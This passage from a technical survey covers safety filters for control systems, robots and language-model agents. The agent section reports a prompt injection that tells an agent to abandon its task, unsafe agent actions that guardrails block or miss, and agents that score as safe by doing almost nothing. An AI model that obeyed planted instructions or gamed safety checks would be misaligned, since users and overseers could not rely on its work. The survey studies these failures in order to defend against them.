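| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | The largest safe set, usually on a grid | A check against stored values |
| Control barrier function | A function that marks a safe set, often smaller than the largest | A one-step optimisation |
| Predictive safety filter | A terminal set, which can be small | An optimisation over the whole plan |
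| Model predictive shielding | A terminal set and a backup policy | A simulation of the backup policy |

The computation needed for the reachability grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. According to Wabersich and Zeilinger, methods that calculate such sets in advance are practical only up to three or four variables, and the racing car model has six. A barrier function takes little computation to use but is hard to find for a nonlinear system. The predictive filter avoids both problems by doing more of the computation while the system is running.

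The filter must finish that work before the next decision is due, which for the racing car, at 80 decisions a second, left 12.5 milliseconds each time. Schoellig and colleagues note that the problem has a standard, efficiently solvable form if the dynamics are linear and the constraints have flat boundaries. With nonlinear dynamics, the problem is generally nonconvex, so a solver can get stuck and miss a plan that exists.

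If the filter doesn't finish computing in time, the system can safely apply the next input from its last plan, as long as the model's error stays within its bounds. Bastani's shield uses a simpler rule: if the simulation runs out of time, it treats the action as unsafe and uses the backup. In both cases, slow computation leads to unnecessary interventions rather than violations.

Earlier filters fixed in advance the controller that corrects for disturbances, which can make the safety margins wider than necessary. In *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis*, Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022) optimise this controller together with the plan. For linear systems, this enlarges the safe set and reduces interventions, but each decision takes more computation. They also offer a version that does all the optimisation in advance but is more cautious.

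### When a disturbance exceeds the bound

The most serious failure happens when the real system behaves worse than the model allows for. Suppose the road is icy and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². It now needs 67 metres to stop, but the filter still lets it get within about 40 metres of the lorry. Even with full braking from there, it hits the lorry at more than 12 m/s. A safety margin meant for slightly worn brakes would be too small to prevent the collision.

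The optimisation problem may also become infeasible, meaning that no plan meets all the conditions. For example, a gust of wind could push a car over the edge of its lane, and then even the first state of every plan would break a constraint. The basic filter cannot find a safe input in this case. The previous plan does not help, because it started from a different state.

Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed a remedy in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021). At every step, their method solves two problems:

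1. The first finds the plan with the smallest total violation. It always has a solution, because a plan may exceed any safety limit at a cost.
2. The second is the usual filter problem, with each limit relaxed by exactly the amount that the first problem found necessary.

If a plan without violations exists, the relaxation is zero and the filter works normally. Otherwise, the method steers the system back towards states from which such a plan exists.

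Relaxing the limits alone would not ensure this return. Suppose the best plan breaks a limit at its tenth step. At the next decision, the same violation is nine steps away and just as large, so the plan's total violation may never fall. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore make the limits slightly stricter at each later step of the plan. As a predicted violation comes closer, the method measures it against a looser limit, so it counts for less. They also add a control barrier function for the last state of the plan and prove that the total violation then falls towards zero.

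The method was tested on a simulated car with a target speed of 5 m/s that had to stay within 2 metres of the centre line. The plan covered 50 steps of 0.05 seconds each. The car started outside the safe set, at the edge of the region from which the theory predicts a recovery, and it returned to the safe set in every run shown.

The proof applies only within that region and only if no further large disturbances follow. It also guarantees only that the system recovers from a violation, not that it avoids one. Recovery is possible after a car crosses a lane marking, but not after it collides with a lorry.

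The smallest total violation can also serve as a warning signal. It is zero while a plan without violations exists and becomes positive once none does, which can happen before the system breaks any real constraint. Because it changes continuously, it indicates how serious the danger is, whereas the basic filter shows only whether a plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest training a neural network to approximate this number, which would replace the long optimisation with a quick one-step check. But the approximation would add its own errors, and they used the full calculation in their simulations.

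## Latent safety filters for camera-guided robots

A predictive safety filter needs equations for the system's motion and for its safety limits. For a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, it is very hard to write equations for how the soft bag bends and empties or for what counts as a spill, although a camera image shows when sweets have spilled. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replaced the motion equations with a learned world model and the safety limits with a classifier trained on labelled images to recognise failure. Their latent safety filter uses both to estimate when a spill has become unavoidable. For example, if the robot yanks up the closed end of the bag, the sweets will fall out even if it then slows down or tilts the bag.

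### The worst margin on the best path

The filter finds these unrecoverable states with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. This method starts from a failure margin, ℓ(*s*), which is positive in safe states and negative in violations. For the car approaching a broken-down lorry, the margin can be the distance between them. It describes only the present, so a car 30 metres from the lorry has a margin of 30 whether parked or travelling at 20 m/s.

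The value function, *V*(*s*), describes the future. Each policy leads to some smallest margin along its path, and the value is the largest of these smallest margins. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives an equivalent definition:

*V*(*s*) = max over policies π of [ min over times *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*s*ₜ) ]

The car in the earlier example needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the lorry is 50 metres away, the car can stop 10 metres short of it, so the value is 10. If the lorry is 30 metres away, the car needs 10 metres more than it has, so the value is −10 even though the margin is 30. A state with a positive margin and a negative value is unrecoverable.

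Comparing every policy directly would take too long. The safety Bellman equation instead relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

*V*(*s*) = min{ ℓ(*s*), max over actions *a* of *V*(f(*s*, *a*)) }

Here f(*s*, *a*) is the next state. The value is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the system can reach in one step. One way to solve the equation is to set *V* equal to ℓ everywhere and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each pass extends the lookahead by one step, as when synthesizing a shield from a safety game. Taking the maximizing action in each state also gives a backup policy.

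Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so later successes can outweigh a failure. Taking the minimum prevents this, because nothing after a failure can raise the value again. The safety critics in AMBS estimate what the task policy will do, whereas *V* assumes the best possible behaviour from now on, so it becomes negative only when no correction can prevent a failure.

### Learning the value in imagination

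An exact solution on a grid is impractical here, because the latent state in one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations had 544 variables. They therefore learn an approximate solution in three parts:

1. The world model learns from recorded images and actions, including some failures. The simulations used a recurrent state-space model. The real robot used DINO-WM, which predicts the image features extracted by a pre-trained vision network called DINOv2.
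2. A small network learns the margin from images labelled safe or failed. Training pushes its output above a positive number for safe images and below the corresponding negative number for failures.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns the value function and the backup policy inside the world model. Each imagined episode starts from a real recorded observation. In the simplest task, episodes lasted only 25 steps, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the training data.

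The third part uses a slightly modified equation:

*V*(*z*) = (1 − γ) ℓ(*z*) + γ min{ ℓ(*z*), max over *a* of E[*V*(*z*′)] }

Here *z* is the latent state, *z*′ is the predicted next state, and E is the average over the possible outcomes under the model. The discount factor γ is just below 1 and makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. Each update covers only one step, but the value of the next state already reflects what could follow it, so the value function can learn about dangers beyond the end of any one imagined episode.

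The average can hide a risk, though. Suppose the best action in some state leads to a value of 1 with 80% probability and −1 with 20% probability. The average of 0.6 looks safe, but one time in five the robot will be unable to avoid failure. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using the worst of several sampled outcomes if more caution is needed.

### One predicted step at run time

Once training is complete, the filter needs very little simulation to check an action:

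1. It encodes the current camera images and predicts the latent state that the proposed action would produce.
2. It looks up the value of that predicted state with the trained network.
3. If the value is above a threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

This filter predicts one step for each decision, while AMBS predicts up to 7,680. The filter's long lookahead happens during training, and the value network stores the result. But as with a safety critic, when the filter vetoes an action, there is no simulated failure to inspect. The filter also lacks a verified terminal safe set, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that it has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can have errors.

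The threshold determines whether the alarm is early enough. Once the value of the current state is negative, it is too late to intervene. The filter therefore checks the state that would follow the proposed action and intervenes while the value is still positive. Nakamura and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 for a simulated robot arm and 0.3 for a real one.

### Tests on a car, blocks and a bag of sweets

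The simplest test used a simulated car that moved at a constant 1 m/s and had to steer around a circular obstacle. The car could not brake, so if it was heading straight for the obstacle's centre, it had to start turning about half a metre before the obstacle. This task is small enough to solve exactly, so Nakamura and colleagues could check the learned values. The camera-based filter classified about 2.7% of safe states as unsafe and about 1.4% of unsafe states as safe. In tests from 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, its backup policy prevented a collision in 240 of them. A filter trained on the car's true position and heading prevented a collision in 246.

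In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. Training penalized the task policy for knocking them over, but it still did so in 36% of runs. The table also includes SQRL, which uses a safety critic to estimate the risk of failure and vetoes actions above a risk limit.

| Filter | Safe success | Red block fell | Task unfinished |
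|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, 10% risk limit | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, 5% risk limit | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced failures from 18 without a filter to 10, without leaving tasks unfinished, whereas the stricter SQRL filter mostly stopped the robot from working. Each row covers only 50 runs, however, so this drop in failures could partly be due to chance.

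In one recorded failure, the value function became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier flagged the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over. The value function therefore had a lead to harm of 14 steps, but the fall was already unavoidable at step 14, so the filter would have had to reject an earlier action to prevent it.

The hardware test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 sequences of random actions, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills, which the researchers labelled by hand. When a person controlling the arm pulled up sharply on the bag's closed end, the filter overrode the movement. It slowed side-to-side movements and did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

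Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter on a deliberately poor policy. It had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the opening was sealed. The policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and in three of those four only one Skittle fell out. The filter did not noticeably affect a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in one run with the filter and one Skittle in one run without it.

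The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which were stiffer than the Skittles bags. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the vision network recognised the bags as similar, while the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

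### When the model imagines an escape

A world model can make much worse mistakes about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the predictions showed the car suddenly jumping to a safe place elsewhere.

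Such a jump can make a fatal action appear to lead to safety. The value function always considers the best available action, so it can favour actions whose consequences the model gets wrong. The backup policy learns from the same predictions, so it may choose such an action in an emergency.

Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty about each transition because the predicted state alone may not reveal the error. After the jump, that state looks like an ordinary safe state from the training data, but the combination of the previous state and the action is unfamiliar.

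### Treating uncertainty as failure

Their filter, UNISafe, adds a group of small networks that all predict the next latent state. Seo and colleagues used five for the robot arms and ten for the car. Each network starts from different random weights and predicts a range of outcomes. The networks tend to agree about transitions that are common in the training data and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The filter calculates their disagreement as

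*u* = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and *u* is zero. If each network confidently predicts something different, the combined prediction is much more spread out than the individual ones, and *u* is large. The measure is meant to respond to missing knowledge but not to ordinary randomness.

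The filter needs a limit above which *u* counts as a failure. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives thresholds from data held back from training. In a simulated block task, they used 100 such recordings as follows:

1. For each recording, they found the level of uncertainty that 95% of its steps did not exceed.
2. They sorted these 100 levels and used the 96th smallest as the limit.

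A new recording of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of staying within the limit for at least 95% of its steps. This restricts false alarms from the uncertainty test in familiar situations, but does not guarantee that the test will detect unfamiliar ones.

The last change is to the margin, which becomes

min{ ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*) }

where ε is the uncertainty limit and κ is a positive constant. The margin is now negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds the limit. When the value function learns from this margin, it treats an unreliable prediction like a spill. It can therefore warn about a familiar state from which the robot could not avoid entering unfamiliar territory. The backup policy also learns to prefer actions whose results the model can predict.

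Seo and colleagues describe an extension that stops the robot when even the backup policy's action is too uncertain, so that a person can take over. They demonstrated this with camera images that differed greatly from the training data.

### What the added caution costs

UNISafe helped most when dangerous situations were rare in the training data. In one version of the car task, the data contained 1,000 drives that stayed away from danger and only 50 random ones. The ordinary latent filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe misclassified 5%. From 181 difficult but safe starting states, the ordinary filter's backup policy avoided a collision 63% of the time, compared with 82% for UNISafe's. With 500 random drives, the two filters classified states equally well.

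In the simulated block task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions. The last row shows a version of UNISafe whose uncertainty measure does not separate missing knowledge from randomness.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Task unfinished | Actions replaced |
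|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe, simpler uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter, but it replaced about five times as many actions. As failures fell, unfinished tasks increased more than successes did. The simpler uncertainty measure prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

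The trade-off was worse with a task policy that had learned by imitation. UNISafe cut its failures from 44% to 15% of runs, but unfinished tasks rose from 4% to 28%. The ordinary latent filter raised failures from 44% to 51%. A shield can therefore make a policy less safe if its world model and backup policy are unreliable.

Seo and colleagues also tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where it must remove a block without collapsing the tower. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had ended in a collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary latent filter, but in only 8% with UNISafe. Because all 50 sequences were dangerous, the test did not measure how often UNISafe would stop safe actions.

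The latent state may make false alarms unavoidable. A world model can discard details that matter for safety, such as the exact position of an obstacle. A safe situation and an unsafe one may then have the same latent state, and a filter that uses only the latent state has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this by sorting recorded transitions into cells of similar latent states and actions. If a cell contains an unsafe transition, a filter that makes one decision per cell can reject it only by rejecting everything else in the cell.

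They define overlap as the share of safe transitions that fall in the same cell as an unsafe one. If 150 of 1,000 safe transitions do, a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least 15% of the safe transitions to reject every recorded unsafe one. A more detailed classifier can distinguish cases within a cell, but it cannot separate two situations with identical latent states and actions.

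Mootz and colleagues also use conformal prediction, but to limit missed hazards instead of false alarms. A 5% limit requires at least 19 held-out examples of unsafe actions. They compared three filters at the same limit in a visual navigation task. The first used the latent state of an ordinary world model, the second used that of a world model also trained on safety labels, and the third used a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels. The third filter rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

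How a filter intervenes also affects how much work the robot completes. The filters built by Nakamura and colleagues and by Seo and colleagues switch completely from the task policy to the backup policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) introduced a filter that corrects actions smoothly instead. In simulations and on a real arm, its task completion rate was twice that of earlier switching methods.

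### Changing the constraint or the vision model

An ordinary latent filter needs a new value function whenever the safety constraint changes. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image of an outcome to avoid, such as sweets in one part of a table. The filter compares the latent state with the encoded image and counts the state as a failure if the two are too similar. During training, random images from the dataset serve as constraints, so one value function can handle many of them.

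In a simulated driving task, AnySafe's backup policy kept the car safe for 92.4% of safe starting states, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle. AnySafe's flexibility did not reduce safety in this test, but Agrawal and colleagues tested only constraint images that the world model had seen during training. Users could also state constraints in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes an earlier navigation system in which a language model translates instructions into constraints for a predictive filter.

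The choice of vision network can determine whether predicting the next state helps. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared filters that predict one step ahead with filters that score the proposed action directly from the current latent state. In one task, a simulated humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl. With DINOv2's detailed image features, prediction reduced violations from 3.52 to 1.86 per episode. With another network, R3M, the world model's predictions were less accurate, and violations rose from 1.88 to 8.14, which is more than the 4.98 the robot averaged without a filter.

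## Predictive guardrails for language-model agents

Language-model agents can browse the web, edit files and send emails, and the damage they do can take a while to appear. Developers usually call a shield around such an agent a guardrail. Most guardrails are reactive, meaning they check only whether the proposed action looks dangerous now. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that a reactive guardrail would probably miss. An agent setting up a Python project changes the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The project now runs, but package managers and other services that need the old version break, and fixing this may require reinstalling the system.

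A predictive guardrail forecasts such consequences before the action runs. The latent safety filters for robots needed a world model trained on recorded movements, including failures. Chen and colleagues instead use a general-purpose language model as the world model. Its training text covers a lot of software, so it can often predict what a command will do even if the agent has never made that mistake.

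### SafePred's loop

SafePred protects agents that operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing. Before the agent starts, a language model turns written safety rules into a list of policies and merges duplicates. Chen and colleagues add a general policy that every action must serve the user's goal. For each proposed action, SafePred then works as follows:

1. The world model receives a text description of the current screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and the policies.
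2. It predicts in words how the screen will change.
3. It predicts the longer-term effect, such as whether the action advances the task, creates an obstacle or causes something irreversible.
4. It lists the policies that the action would violate and explains why. A fixed rule converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the agent executes the action. Otherwise SafePred blocks it, explains the predicted harm and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes a new action, which goes through the same check.

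In one example, a user asked the agent to indent some lines of code. The screen also showed a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in material the agent will read. The instruction was to stop working, and the agent proposed to declare the task failed. The world model predicted that the screen would stay the same but the task would end unfinished. It listed two violated policies, gave a risk score of 0.8 and recommended ignoring the message and selecting the lines.

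In SafePred, the agent serves as its own backup policy. The same model that proposed the unsafe action also proposes the replacement, so the replacement is only as good as the model's response to the explanation. SafePred allows a limited number of attempts, and the published algorithm does not specify what happens after the last one fails.

SafePred is designed not to simulate a long series of screens. Language models used as world models mostly predict one step at a time, and Chen and colleagues expect longer rollouts to drift from reality, much as errors accumulate in learned models of games. An attacker may also plant an instruction on a page that the agent has not opened yet, and a rollout from the current screen might not include it. Step 3 therefore predicts the overall effect directly from the next screen. This makes it more like a safety critic than a rollout, although an engineer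 can read its reasons. It has no fixed horizon and does not estimate how many steps away the harm is.

### Results on OS-Harm and WASP

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP, with GPT-4o as the agent. The 100 OS-Harm tasks they used involve office software, email, a browser and a code editor. WASP plants malicious instructions on GitHub and Reddit pages. The main reactive competitor was HarmonyGuard, which compares the agent's output with written policies and suggests corrections. Both guardrails ran on the language model Qwen3-Max. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety policies and the share it completed.

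| Guardrail | OS-Harm, policies followed | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, policies followed | WASP, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies added to prompt | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred had the best results on both benchmarks, and it increased both task completion and safety, which is unusual for a shield. But these results provide little evidence about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classify every WASP attack as a short-term risk, and they took SafePred's policies from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so SafePred had a description of the violations to look for.

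Chen and colleagues identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with a long-term risk, such as storing a password in plain text. Without a guardrail, the agent followed the policies in 41 of them, leaving three to improve. SafePred and the general safety prompt both raised this to 44, but the agent completed only one task with the prompt. With HarmonyGuard, it stayed at 41. The paper reports that the agent completed 35% of these tasks with SafePred, but that is the paper's figure for the whole benchmark and does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 44. The other published figures imply 11 completed tasks with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail and three with HarmonyGuard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely include delayed or cumulative harm.

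Chen and colleagues also had each guardrail label steps in recorded WASP episodes as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%, with false alarms on 4.5% and 5.2% of safe steps. The reactive classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was right 89.4% of the time, with false alarms on only 2.5%. SafePred was therefore only slightly better at recognising unsafe actions, and much of its advantage in the live tests may come from what it does after blocking one. When they removed the step-by-step explanations on the long-term tasks, the agent still followed every policy but completed only seven tasks.

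SafePred increased the average number of tokens per task from about 133,000 to 248,000 and nearly tripled the running time, to about the same as with HarmonyGuard. A smaller version, trained to imitate larger models' predictions, kept the agent within the policies in 94% of OS-Harm tasks. Its training examples also came from OS-Harm, so this result does not show how well it would work elsewhere.

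### DreamGuard: predicting risk without text

Writing out a forecast for every action is slow. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured average times of 7 to 19 seconds per SafePred check, depending on the benchmark. Their own guardrail takes about 25 milliseconds because it predicts a latent state instead of text.

DreamGuard uses a small language model only to convert the task, the observations and the actions into lists of numbers. A recurrent state-space model, the type used in latent shielding, then summarises the episode in a latent state of fixed size, so a check does not become slower as the episode gets longer. For each proposed action, the model predicts the next latent state, and two small networks score it:

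- The hazard score estimates whether the action itself would cause harm.
- The accumulated-risk score estimates whether harm is close. Its training target is 1 for the hazardous action and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at any earlier step.

The second score is meant for episodes in which each step looks routine, such as one where an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to it. DreamGuard averages this score over recent steps and combines it with the hazard score. It blocks the action if the hazard score reaches one threshold and puts it on hold if the combined score reaches another. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal prediction, using the highest score that each safe episode reached. The false-alarm limit therefore applies to whole episodes, which is stricter than a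 limit for single steps.

DreamGuard was trained on part of SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up gradually, and tested on the rest. It raised an alarm before the first hazardous action in 26 of 27 unsafe episodes (96.3%), 3.63 steps ahead on average, and raised false alarms in one of 27 safe episodes (3.7%). These results are excellent, but the test was small. Because the average lead was more than three steps, some alarms must have come at steps where the training target was zero. Both networks receive the user's instruction, so DreamGuard may sometimes recognise a risky kind of task rather than an approaching hazard.

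DreamGuard gave much less early warning on three other benchmarks, which mostly contain immediate hazards, with an average lead of less than one step on each. With the same thresholds, false alarms rose to 29.4% of safe episodes on AgentDojo, 13.6% on Agent Security Bench and 9.8% on ASSE-Security, so the thresholds did not keep false alarms within budget on new tasks. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard raised an alarm before the first hazardous action in 34.8% of unsafe episodes. It raised an alarm at some point in 77.2%, including any alarms after the hazardous action. An alarm on the hazardous action itself is still in time, because DreamGuard checks each action before it runs.

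In a live test with 100 ASSE-Security cases and simulated tools, GPT-5.1 was the agent:

| Guardrail | Safe outcome in 48 unsafe cases | Completed, of 52 harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TS-Guard (reactive) | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard's lead over TS-Guard is only three cases, so this test doesn't show that prediction beats a good reactive guardrail. SafePred did far worse than in its developers' own tests. It was designed for computer screens and depends on its list of policies, which could explain some of the difference. Lin and colleagues were also testing a competitor. DreamGuard only interrupts the agent, whereas SafePred suggests what to do instead.

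### Prediction as advice and as a veto

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of prediction, because the guardrails also differ in their models, policies and feedback. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, kept the agent the same and varied how it received the forecasts:

- **No prediction:** the agent acts on its own judgement.
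- **Advice:** the agent can ask a world model about a proposed action, and it can ignore the answer.
- **Veto:** a guardrail checks proposed actions and blocks those with too high a predicted risk. The agent receives the forecast and revises its proposal, and the guardrail checks the new version.

The forecasts followed SafePred's approach. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and world model. Most existing guardrails use some form of veto. For example, Zhao and colleagues describe SeerGuard, a guardrail for phone agents that screens the user's instruction and then checks actions against a predicted next screen.

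They used two benchmarks. HarnessAudit uses digital workflows and gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the agent respects limits on tools, resources and information. IS-Bench uses simulated household tasks, and the table gives the percentage of them that the agent completed with every safety check confirmed.

| Model | Workflow safety: none | Advice | Veto | Safe household success: none | Advice | Veto |
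|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 22.98 | 24.22 | 22.36 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 20.38 | 20.00 | 32.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 28.29 | 28.86 | 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 27.50 | 22.00 | 26.00 |

In the digital workflows, the veto improved safety for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. It also lowered the task-completion score by 8.4 points for GLM, 4.7 for GPT and 1.2 for Qwen, but not for Gemini. Advice lowered safety for Qwen and GLM and raised it slightly for GPT and Gemini. In the household tasks, the veto increased safe success only for Gemini.

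Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. Forecasts can't have caused that drop, though the mention of an extra tool might have. The veto's effects on Qwen and GPT in the household tasks were smaller than this drop, so they aren't evidence of benefit or harm. The workflow results look more stable. Zhao and colleagues' three separate baselines for Qwen without prediction differ by only two points. When they used Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the world model for Qwen, the veto again improved safety and advice again reduced it.

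One reason advice helped so little is that the agents usually did not ask for it. They asked in 25% to 47% of workflow episodes and in at most 16% of household ones. In the workflows, agents usually proposed a different action after a consultation, but Zhao and colleagues recorded a change from unsafe to safe in no more than 20% of cases. Some agents treated a low-risk forecast as permission. One drafted a compliance report and consulted the world model, which found no violations. The agent then filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

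A veto can also fail. In one case, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow this, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model then rated the hazard as manageable with careful pouring and gave a risk score of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

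Each time the agent proposes an action, the guardrail has another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly allowed a dangerous action 20% of the time, and each check were independent, the action would get through within three attempts about 49% of the time. A shield that uses its own tested backup policy avoids this problem.

The veto also raised average token use per task from about 135,000 to 850,000 in the workflows (a factor of 6.31) and from 45,000 to 141,000 in the household tasks (a factor of 3.15). Each check repeats the history and the policies, and each block adds another proposal and another check. Advice roughly doubled token use in the workflows and barely changed it in the household tasks, where agents seldom asked for advice.

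### How far ahead the forecasts reach

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agent's decisions. They gave seven language models the beginning of a recorded episode and a proposed action. Each model had to predict whether the action at a given step would be risky, looking up to six steps ahead in the workflows and three in the household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first step.

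The most useful measure here is risk recall, the share of risky actions that the model detects. Accuracy can be misleading because most actions are safe. If 10% were risky, a model that never gave a warning would be 90% accurate with a recall of zero. Several models had much lower recall after the first step, even when their accuracy hardly changed. The results appear as curves without exact figures. The decline was not always steady, and recall recovered at later steps in some of the household results. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, had comparatively stable recall when it predicted the later step directly.

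This test is demanding because the model has to predict both the agent's actions and the environment's responses, and it has to get the step right. If it expects a leak at step 4 and the leak happens at step 3, the test counts one missed risk and one false alarm, even though the warning would have been useful at step 1. The decline therefore does not prove that language models cannot foresee delayed harm, but it does mean that a guardrail's success in blocking the current action is weak evidence of how early it can warn.

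The test also compared direct forecasts with step-by-step ones, in which the model first predicts the steps in between. Neither was better for every model. For Qwen3.5-27B in the workflows, with the full policies available, step-by-step forecasts were more accurate at step 6 but detected fewer risks. This result offers some support for SafePred's decision to avoid long rollouts, but it comes from only one model in one setting.

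### When the forecast is wrong

To test whether agents use the content of a forecast, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the feedback in the veto condition. They removed the explanation, damaged its key words, or replaced it with unrelated text or with filler. These four changes left the world model's risk judgement intact. A fifth also reversed the judgement, so the guardrail tended to block actions predicted to be safe and allow those predicted to be risky. In a separate test, they replaced the forecast with the real result of running the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment.

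The results for Qwen3.5-27B in the workflows were as follows:

| Feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal veto | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Veto with unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Veto with reversed judgement | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Veto with sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Safety was higher with an unrelated explanation than with the real one, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that a safety gain does not prove that the agent used the forecast. This is correct, but the result doesn't show that prediction is unnecessary, because the unrelated text changed only what the agent read after a block. The original judgement still determined what the guardrail blocked. The real explanation also helped the agent finish its work, as completion dropped by more than 10 points without it.

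An agent can get a high safety score by doing almost nothing. With Gemini, reversing the veto's judgement produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. Most of the proposals were probably safe, so the reversed veto would have blocked most of them. Inactivity could also explain part of GLM's safety gain from the normal veto, which came with a large drop in completion. It doesn't explain Qwen's gain of 8.3 points well, because completion fell by only 1.2.

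Agents may also benefit from having to reconsider. Even if the explanation is useless, a blocked agent learns that something may be wrong and gets another attempt. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and world model, so some of the gain may come from asking that model a second, more focused question about safety. The recorded reasoning shows that agents can spot hazards without a separate forecast. One agent turned off an electric fan before cleaning it because of the risk of electric shock.

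The corrupted forecasts cannot show how much of the gain comes from the agent reconsidering its action. Testing that would require random vetoes at the same rate, with the same instruction to revise. If these worked as well as the real vetoes, the forecasts would be adding nothing. Gemini's results suggest that the forecasts help, at least for that model. Removing the explanation, damaging it or replacing it with unrelated text reduced both safety and completion, while using the sandbox result raised safety from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved completion. For Qwen and GLM, the sandbox was no better than an ordinary forecast. Even a correct result for the next step cannot reveal a violation that depends on later actions. A shield with an exact model and a short horizon has the same limitation.

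### Evidence that the content of forecasts matters

The clearest evidence in favour of forecasts comes from *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026). It trained a language-model guardrail to write a short summary of what is likely to happen and then judge whether the episode is safe. During training, a summary earned a higher reward if it matched the recorded future and if it led to a correct judgement. The second condition discourages summaries that are accurate but irrelevant to safety.

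They then varied the summary and measured how often attacks or other unsafe behaviour succeeded, averaged over three benchmarks. The rate was 12.3% without a summary, 7.2% with the predicted summary, and 5.2% with a summary of what really happened next. The predicted summary also raised the completion rate for harmless tasks from 55.7% to 68.0%, so it did not make the guardrail safer just by blocking more.

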